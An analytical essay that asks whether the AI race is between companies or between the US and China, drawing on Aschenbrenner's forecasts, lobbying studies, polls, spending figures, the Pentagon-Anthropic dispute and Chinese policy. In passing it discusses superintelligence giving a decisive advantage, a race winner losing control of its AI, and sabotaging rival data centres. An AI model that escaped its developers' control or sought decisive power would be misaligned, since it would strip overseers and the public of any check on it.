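# Is the AI race among companies or among nations?

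## What the two views claim and what each predicts

A handful of companies develop most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those that train the most capable models are usually called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete with one another for customers, capital and staff. Most frontier labs are American, and their strongest foreign competitors are Chinese. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to hold those competitors back with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China.

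Many politicians and executives describe AI development as a race between the United States and China. On this national view, the contest is fundamentally between states, which use companies to compete. Other writers take a corporate view, in which the contest is fundamentally between companies and states have a secondary role. Much policy depends on which view is right. If states are racing, a company that slows down for safety may help a foreign power gain ground. If companies are racing, a government could slow all its domestic labs together without any of them falling behind another.

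Both views describe a race to build the same technology. The labs hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Some also aim for superintelligence, which would far exceed any human in nearly every field. Either goal takes enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run their models.

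### How a race of firms might become a race of states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for the national view in Situational Awareness, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He builds his argument in steps, starting with premises that have little to do with geopolitics.

In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner extrapolates from past trends. The compute used for the largest models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were contributing roughly another threefold. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute" about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years, though his own estimate was around 100,000-fold. A jump of that size had separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, from GPT-4, which in 2023 outscored most high-school students on standard exams. He thought it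 "strikingly plausible" that, after another such jump, models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Those models would then speed up AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the labs could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. These automated researchers would have to share limited compute for their experiments, so he assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress only ten times faster. At that rate, a decade of algorithmic advances would still fit into a year, and superintelligence might follow AGI in less than a year.

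Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that of the US-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. With weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, the coalition won a ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, against at least 20,000 on the Iraqi side. Superintelligent researchers might make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. He thinks it could even let its holder find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of beliefs the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. As the paper points out, the doctrine assumes that the winner can control the system.

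Aschenbrenner argues that China could catch up by building up its own industry and by stealing from American labs. Its factories could already make chips good enough for training, though the same performance cost two to three times as much. Over the previous decade, it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Security at the American labs was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or the finished models.

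He therefore predicts that the US government will take charge by 2027 or 2028, a step he calls The Project. The labs will "voluntarily" merge, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. Companies might keep their legal form, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do when they work for the Pentagon. Finally, he argues that a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months to make sure its systems are safe, which a two-month lead would not allow. He considers an early treaty with China unrealistic because the temptation to break it would be too great, and he would offer Beijing a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

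The first two steps apply to companies as well as states. Companies have themselves argued that a lead makes it easier to pull further ahead. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck predicting that the firms with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The claim about military power, together with a prediction of how governments will react to it, makes the contest a national one. Aschenbrenner is fairly open about this. He describes the labs as startups "with all the usual commercial incentives", warns that competition could push them to rush, and says the Chinese government has yet to wake up to AGI. His essay is best read as a forecast that a race among companies will become a race among states.

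That conversion is also the easiest step to doubt. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the premises about investment, capability and military importance, but disputes that a government takeover follows from them. Aschenbrenner's own example supports the objection, since Boeing built the B-29 bomber in partnership with the military and remained a private company throughout.

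So far, his dated technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found in May 2026 that most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course. Most of the political ones had not come true. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he predicted, and no coalition of democracies had formed. In early December the labs were still separate companies. By then AI agents had taken over a crucial part of AI engineering, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as perhaps an early stage of the feedback loop in his second step. These results are provisional because his deadlines for AGI and The Project are at least a year away, but automation has so far advanced considerably without the state control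 he expected to accompany it.

Early critics mostly focused on the technology. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models could not reason and that AGI by 2027 rested on leaps of faith. Later models have made that argument largely outdated, but his point that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund on the same thesis has held up better. The fund, Situational Awareness LP, mainly invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* put its assets at over $1.5 billion in 2026. A financial interest does not make an argument false, but a fund of this kind can profit whenever companies build data centres, whether or not a government ever takes charge of them.

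### If states did race

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner concedes that a country falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's data centres while it still could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, bases a policy on this incentive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence could sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Because each side would know that the other could do this, neither would make such a bid.

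Such a threat can deter only if a government notices the bid in time. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way one counts missiles, that tests of those capabilities are imprecise, and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Experts also disagree about whether cyberattacks would work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has set out changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Bombing risks escalation between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Drawing on studies by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at the research organisation RAND and by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over what looks like harmless computing, but they do not rule it out. The United States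 risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as badly. These objections are reasons to doubt that sabotage would dependably keep the peace, but they are much weaker reasons to think a frightened state would not try it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the premises of the national view are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first, then a state about to lose the race faces the end of its independence and has every reason to attack beforehand. The race therefore makes war between great powers more likely. Haste also raises the chance that the winner loses control of what it has built, and a winner that keeps control would hold power that could overwhelm liberal democracy at home. So the more strongly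 someone believes that superintelligence would be decisive, the more reason they have to oppose the race. Aschenbrenner would reply that a large enough lead removes most of the danger. The two sides disagree on this point because a large American lead is exactly what a rival would fear.

This argument makes a government's absence from the race hard to interpret. The government may think superintelligence unlikely, or it may expect it and have drawn Katzke and Futerman's conclusion. Its absence shows that no state contest is under way at present, but not that the state is indifferent.

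Other critics reject the premise of a decisive lead. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson write in Lawfare that the race has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy what the leader knows. Leaks are also half of Aschenbrenner's explanation of how China catches up, and his argument for a decisive lead holds only if the government stops them. Much of his case for The Project therefore rests on security.

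### The corporate view

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, gave the opposing view its best-known name. The fiction is that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage. He identifies the assumptions behind this idea, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely. He grants that such a point may plausibly come, but disputes that the two states are racing towards it now. With Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, he wrote in The Wire China that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. They argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal, and that American firms invoke China when they lobby against regulation.

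He calls the fiction dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. If Washington acts as though Beijing were racing, Beijing may conclude that it has to race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries are rivals in AI, as they are in other fields, and expect them to remain so for now, but deny that this rivalry drives the labs towards AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sceptical and do not think a race to AGI has begun, although they note that most industry leaders are calling for one. Companies benefit from the race framing, the description of AI development as a contest that one country must win, but this does not establish the corporate view, because a warning about China can be both profitable and true.

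### Whether this is an arms race

Security scholars define "arms race" more strictly than newspapers do, as a reciprocal military build-up in which two or more states enlarge or improve their forces in response to each other. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security applied that definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that military competition in AI was real and risky but did not meet it. Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of autonomous weapons, had already objected to the term in *The Frame Problem* (2019), arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon in itself, and that armies are one of its many users.

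Spending fits their description. According to Transformer, the US Defense Department's request for AI funding more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The frontier companies are putting hundreds of billions into AGI. Companies do most of the AI development, and they do it for a commercial market.

A defender of the national view can answer, as Aschenbrenner does, that nuclear physics was also general-purpose. He expects AGI to end up in a category "more like nukes than the internet". But the order of events weakens the comparison. Governments built the bomb before there were civilian power stations, whereas AI reached hundreds of millions of ordinary customers while its decisive military use was still a forecast. Even so, Scharre's and Roff's point is about the term "arms race". States can compete hard over trade, standards and industrial strength without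 an arms race, so much of the national view would hold even if there were none.

### Four tests

Better evidence comes from conduct. The two views lead to different expectations on four points.

| Test | If the race is among nations | If the race is among companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Governments supply or direct most of the capital | Investors, lenders and customers supply it |
| Who decides? | Officials choose what the labs train, release and sell | Executives and boards choose, within legal limits |
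| Whose moves do the labs respond to? | Those of the rival state and its programmes | Those of whichever company threatens their business |
| Which interest prevails when the two conflict? | The state's, and companies absorb the loss | The companies', through lobbying, exemptions or delay |

A government that buys a finished product is a customer, and its payment is little evidence of who directs the work. A government that forbids a sale has set a limit, which is a weaker form of control than choosing what a lab builds. On the third test, alarm at a Chinese rival does not by itself support the national view. If a Chinese company publishes a cheaper model and American labs cut their prices, that is ordinary competition across a border. It favours the national view only if the Chinese state was behind the model or the labs responded for reasons other than business. The fourth test should count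 most, because the two views predict different behaviour only when company and country want different things.

The tests may well give conflicting results. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Companies might pay for the work and direct it while states decide where chips may go. The answer might also differ between the two countries or change with time. On Aschenbrenner's own timetable, the tests should favour the corporate view today and the national view by 2028. If there are two races, they could move at different speeds, and we would still need to know which one sets the pace. One way to frame that question is whether the American labs would slow down if China's effort stopped tomorrow.

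## Who has described AI as a race with China, and why

American warnings about an AI race with China go back to 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Since then, executives, investors and officials of both parties have repeated them, often to support contradictory policies. Those who hold the corporate view say companies use fear of China to justify a race among themselves. Several researchers have examined speeches, testimony and lobbying papers to see who promoted the framing and what they wanted.

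### From China's 2017 plan to the 2025 Action Plan

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry described AI as a race with China from 2017 to 2025, and Transformer's companion article sets out much of the evidence. In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic, presenting the contest as at least as important as the space race. That year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was "a sales pitch".

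Facebook soon used the argument to warn against regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A news photographer captured his notes, which included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case senators proposed splitting up Facebook. Two years earlier he had tried to court the Chinese government, including by jogging around Tiananmen Square.

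The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (April 2023) examines this use of China as an argument against regulation. The institute reviewed lobbying papers, speeches and bills on antitrust, privacy and public funding for AI. In 2021, for example, an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce later cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill.

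While American companies were warning that antitrust enforcement would help China, the Chinese government was writing data-protection laws and tightening its own antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies. The AI Now Institute picked its examples to make a case, so they cannot show how often the companies' argument worked. It did not always work. In July 2021, President Biden signed an order that took the opposite position, that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

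By then the framing had spread well beyond the companies. In a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, Andrew Yang said America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied that talk of an arms race was wrong and counterproductive, though they agreed that China's strengths in AI were a serious concern. Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report in 2021, the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Although many of its members came from industry, the commission also described the concentration of AI in a few large companies as a threat to American competitiveness. When it closed that October, Schmidt founded a privately funded successor with the same goals, the Special Competitive Studies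 Project.

The Biden White House adopted the commission's ideas and brought in some of its people. According to WIRED reporting that Transformer cites, the export controls of October 2022 were largely the work of a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, senior officials increasingly worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give a decisive strategic advantage to whichever country built it first.

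Officials in this period acted on a belief about the technology, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposed the controls they imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply persuaded Washington that it was in a race. Industry influence was more indirect. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's thinking. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

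Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three themes that industry witnesses raised and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building technology that carried American values. Leach calls the last theme "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach" to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

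Leach does not count how often each theme came up, and the study's method cannot show that senators got their views from the witnesses. Coons made that remark at the first of the six hearings, after six years of similar talk in Washington. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry, but the study's list labels only eight of the 21 simply as "tech industry". Several others were former employees or academics with industry ties.

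Donald Trump kept the race framing but revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In March, companies sent the White House proposals for a new AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses these proposals, along with speeches and hearings, to document what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained about the burden of state AI laws. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The plan, released in July, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance", and Trump launched it at an event called "Winning the AI Race". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* observed that the calls to beat China were coming largely from inside the industry.

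Abiri is a legal scholar arguing for a position, and the quotations illustrate the belief but don't measure how common it was. Grouping them together also obscures differences in what the companies wanted. Anthropic also wrote of American dominance in its submission, but it asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models for security risks.

Abiri finds similar language in Beijing. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and a Chinese computer scientist wrote in the People's Daily that AI was a commanding height in great-power competition. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the race narrative. His claim is specifically about a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance, and none of Abiri's Chinese quotations mentions either. It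 does not extend to the broader idea that AI is a field of national rivalry, which the two governments express in much the same way.

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared the two countries more systematically, looking at how US officials, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and users of Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu discussed the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in the months after its release. DeepSeek had trained the model on reduced-specification chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China under the export controls. US officials took this as evidence that the controls had gaps, while Xinhua took it as evidence that the blockade had failed. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

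Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race reinforces itself. Export controls lead to a weaker chip, a Chinese lab does well with it, and its success becomes a reason for more controls. This loop could occur in a real race too, so it does not show that the race is a fiction. The comparison suggests that national rivalry mainly preoccupied officials, and that even people who followed the technology closely were less concerned with it. But it covers only one model, and people who post about AI are hardly typical of the public.

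### One premise, opposite requests

By 2025 nearly every large American AI company was citing competition with China. The table lists what the main advocates have asked for and draws mostly on Transformer and Abiri.

| Advocate | Requests made in the name of the race | What the advocate could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training, relief from state laws | Compute, public contracts, cheaper data |
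| Meta | No break-up, looser rules on facial recognition, no patchwork of state AI laws | Its present size and freer use of personal data |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Military contracts |
| Marc Andreessen's investment firm | Defeat of California's 2024 AI safety bill, light regulation generally | Lower costs for the companies it funds |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, action against Chinese copying of American models | Weaker Chinese competitors |
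| Nvidia | Fewer limits on chip sales to China | A large market |

Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was urging more military spending on AI. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It backs candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". OpenAI's submission of March 2025 mentions China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including the one on copyright.

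The advocates disagree most about chip policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2024 that an alliance of democracies should develop AI quickly and deny its rivals advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) expands on this idea with two scenarios. In one, the US government stops chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese labs stay only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that the larger lead would also make AI safer, because companies in close competition would skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The company dislikes the word "race", which it says wrongly implies a finish line, but *2028* also calls the competition "in large part a race for compute".

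Nvidia drew the opposite conclusion. Under Jensen Huang, the company called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, agreed. He defined winning as most of the world running on American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than that China have a strong reason to build its own chips.

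The two camps disagree about whether selling chips to China would slow its own chip industry. Anthropic says it would not, because Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls and will pursue self-sufficiency in any case. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that American chips would give Chinese firms time to fill their gaps until they could compete worldwide, as had happened with 5G telephone networks. The estimates for Huawei are strong evidence that the controls are having an effect now, but they are less relevant to Nvidia's concern about what Chinese industry could do after a decade without foreign competition.

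They also disagree about how soon AGI will come. If it is close, a year's lead in compute could be decisive and lost sales would hardly matter, but market share may matter more if AGI is far off. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Recent progress has made that position harder to defend. Firefox's developers, with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

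People who agree that there is a race with China can still disagree about whether to sell it chips, because the answer depends on further assumptions. Each company has adopted the assumptions that suit its business. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese labs, while Nvidia sells chips and had customers in China. This pattern is the best evidence in these studies for the corporate view. It suggests that companies often use the race to justify policies they would have wanted anyway.

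### Whether interested advocates can be right

Facebook had a strong interest in saying that a break-up would help Chinese firms, but economists could still test whether it would. Studies of the race framing mostly don't include such tests. They document who made the argument and what they asked for, but don't establish whether China is racing.

Some people who take the race seriously have little to gain from it. The AI Futures Project neither trains frontier models nor sells chips, yet its *Why America Wins* predicts an AI arms race and argues that America's advantage in compute will decide it. Even some critics accept part of the premise. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea of a single decisive finish line but calls the competition and its risks real.

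Some companies' positions cost them money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from China and other restricted countries. Chhabra, now Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate that no other frontier lab had done so. He worked on the export controls under Biden, so his views predate his job at Anthropic. Anthropic may also benefit from the policy. It accuses Chinese labs of copying its models through fraudulent accounts, and turning away Chinese-owned customers may make that harder. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would have found it easier to follow Nvidia's example.

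Sincere belief and commercial interest are therefore difficult to separate, and in Anthropic's case they probably reinforce each other. The concern about China started with Beijing's 2017 plan, not with the companies, and security officials held it for their own reasons. Companies used it to support a long list of requests, many of which had little to do with China.

### What voters say

Politicians who talk about the race often suggest that Americans want to win it. Polls support this claim only when the question omits the possible downsides.

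RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people, found that most respondents considered American leadership in AI important. Pew Research Center (2026) found less enthusiasm in a survey of adults on June 22–28, 2026. In that survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Among those who named a leader, three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

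Support for speed is much lower when pollsters offer caution as the alternative. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that Balara (2025) reported in December, 8 in 10 favoured "a careful approach" to developing AI in order to manage risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Caution was a rather easy choice, since the pollsters did not tell voters that it might mean losing the race.

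On April 3–7, 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter regulation and keeping the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). A majority chose stricter regulation even though the question said it might hand the lead to China. The AI Policy Institute also tried to make the choice hard in its June 10–11 survey of 1,007 likely voters, by pairing most options with the strongest objection to them (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Respondents preferred mandatory safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. They came from online panels that people join voluntarily, which makes the sample less reliable than a random one.

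These surveys sampled different groups and asked different questions, so the differences between their results don't precisely measure the effect of wording. It also matters who sponsored each survey. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll whose result suited its sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies.

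Gallup's research with Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Schmidt's group has promoted the race with China since 2021 and has argued for "non-regulatory approaches" to AI. Respondents wanted the United States to advance, but majorities also favoured government regulation, independent testing and cooperation with other countries.

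## Who pays, who decides and whether China is racing

Private money pays for nearly all of the American AI effort. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital spending for the year to reach $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but most of the money goes on data centres, chips and power.

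Federal AI spending is tiny by comparison. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, counted new federal contracts that mentioned AI in their descriptions between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, a little under $3 billion a year. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, nearly all of it for the Defense Department. Even that is about an eighth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. The search would miss secret work, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

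| Spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts, October 2026 |
| Federal AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Committed |
| Potential value of the same contracts | $91.8 billion | Upper limit over several years |
| Pentagon data centres and AI supercomputers, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | Requested |
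| Pentagon autonomous warfare office, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested |

The Pentagon wants to be more than a customer for AI. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes the Pentagon's $29.5 billion request as a plan for computing that the government itself would own. That would lend real support to the view that the race is among nations, though the request is only about 4% of the four companies' spending. Congress may not provide the money. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a "sovereign" AI programme, possibly part of the same plan, that depends entirely on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget bills with a simple Senate majority. The White House wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, but by August none of the three defence committees that had drafted their bills had addressed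 it, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026).

The largest request is mainly for drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the autonomous warfare office's budget was $225.9 million the year before. An increase that large could be part of a military competition with China, but it has little to do with building AGI.

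Investors also influence how companies spend. Meta's shares fell 8% after it reported results in July 2026. One asset manager partly blamed Meta's lack of a clear plan to rent out its computing power, according to a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, 金融界's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026).

### What the American state controls

The government does control several things that the companies need. It licenses exports of advanced chips, so it can decide which foreign customers Nvidia may supply and where American companies may build abroad. It is also a large buyer and can set conditions on what it buys. At home, federal and local authorities issue permits for data centres and power lines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in his testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), calls energy a growing bottleneck and asks for faster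 permits and grid connections. Officials can use these powers to speed up or obstruct a company's plans, but not to choose what it trains.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 tested whether the state could go further. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the military used the model.

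In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

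The courts have since disagreed with each other. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and she struck down both the contractor ban and the designation. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models could shut down during military operations. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

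The government could therefore punish a lab, at a cost Anthropic estimates in the billions of dollars, but it did not get the terms it wanted. Hegseth came closest to commanding the company when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. He excluded the company instead, so no court has decided whether forcing it to comply would have been legal.

Competition among the companies gave the state much of its leverage. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because he had other suppliers, as he told the company at the February meeting. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

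Officials also disagreed about what they wanted. Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, while defending the ban in court. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A government organising its labs for a national race would be unlikely to shut out one of the strongest. A supporter of the national view could reply that the threats were an early attempt at the control Aschenbrenner predicts. Even so, the dispute was over how the military could use a finished product, not what Anthropic should build.

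### Whose moves the labs respond to

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" because a chatbot that answered questions directly could threaten its search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

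Three years later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a code red of his own. Google had released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in early December Altman told staff to put off work on advertising and on shopping and health agents to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released rival coding models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, within minutes of each other.

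In these cases American companies were responding to each other and competing for customers. These are prominent examples, not a complete record, and American labs do react to Chinese ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented Chinese campaigns of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chan told Congress that American AI leaders were now sharing information to stop it. Such cooperation between fierce competitors against foreign rivals looks more like national competition, though a company would want to stop others from copying its products whatever their nationality.

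### What Beijing has asked for

The Chinese government's main plans for AI are mostly about using it. The State Council's 2017 plan supported basic research, including on brain-inspired computing, but its best-known targets were a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

The "AI+" initiative of August 2025 is more explicitly about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. The State Council wanted AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it set no target date for AGI. Chan picks out two priorities in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, neither of which is a programme to build AGI. One is "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The other is "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls,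 especially in chips.

Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would make the statement much less ambitious.

Chan concludes that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member now at Georgetown University, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment have also questioned whether Beijing is racing towards it. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would probably gather its scarce chips into one project. Beijing has planned where data centres should go but has left many companies to compete for computing power.

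Chinese companies also invest far less than American ones. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. This gap is weaker evidence about Beijing's intentions than it looks, because export controls and a shortage of capital would hold Chinese companies back even if Beijing wanted to race. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption to both these constraints and policy.

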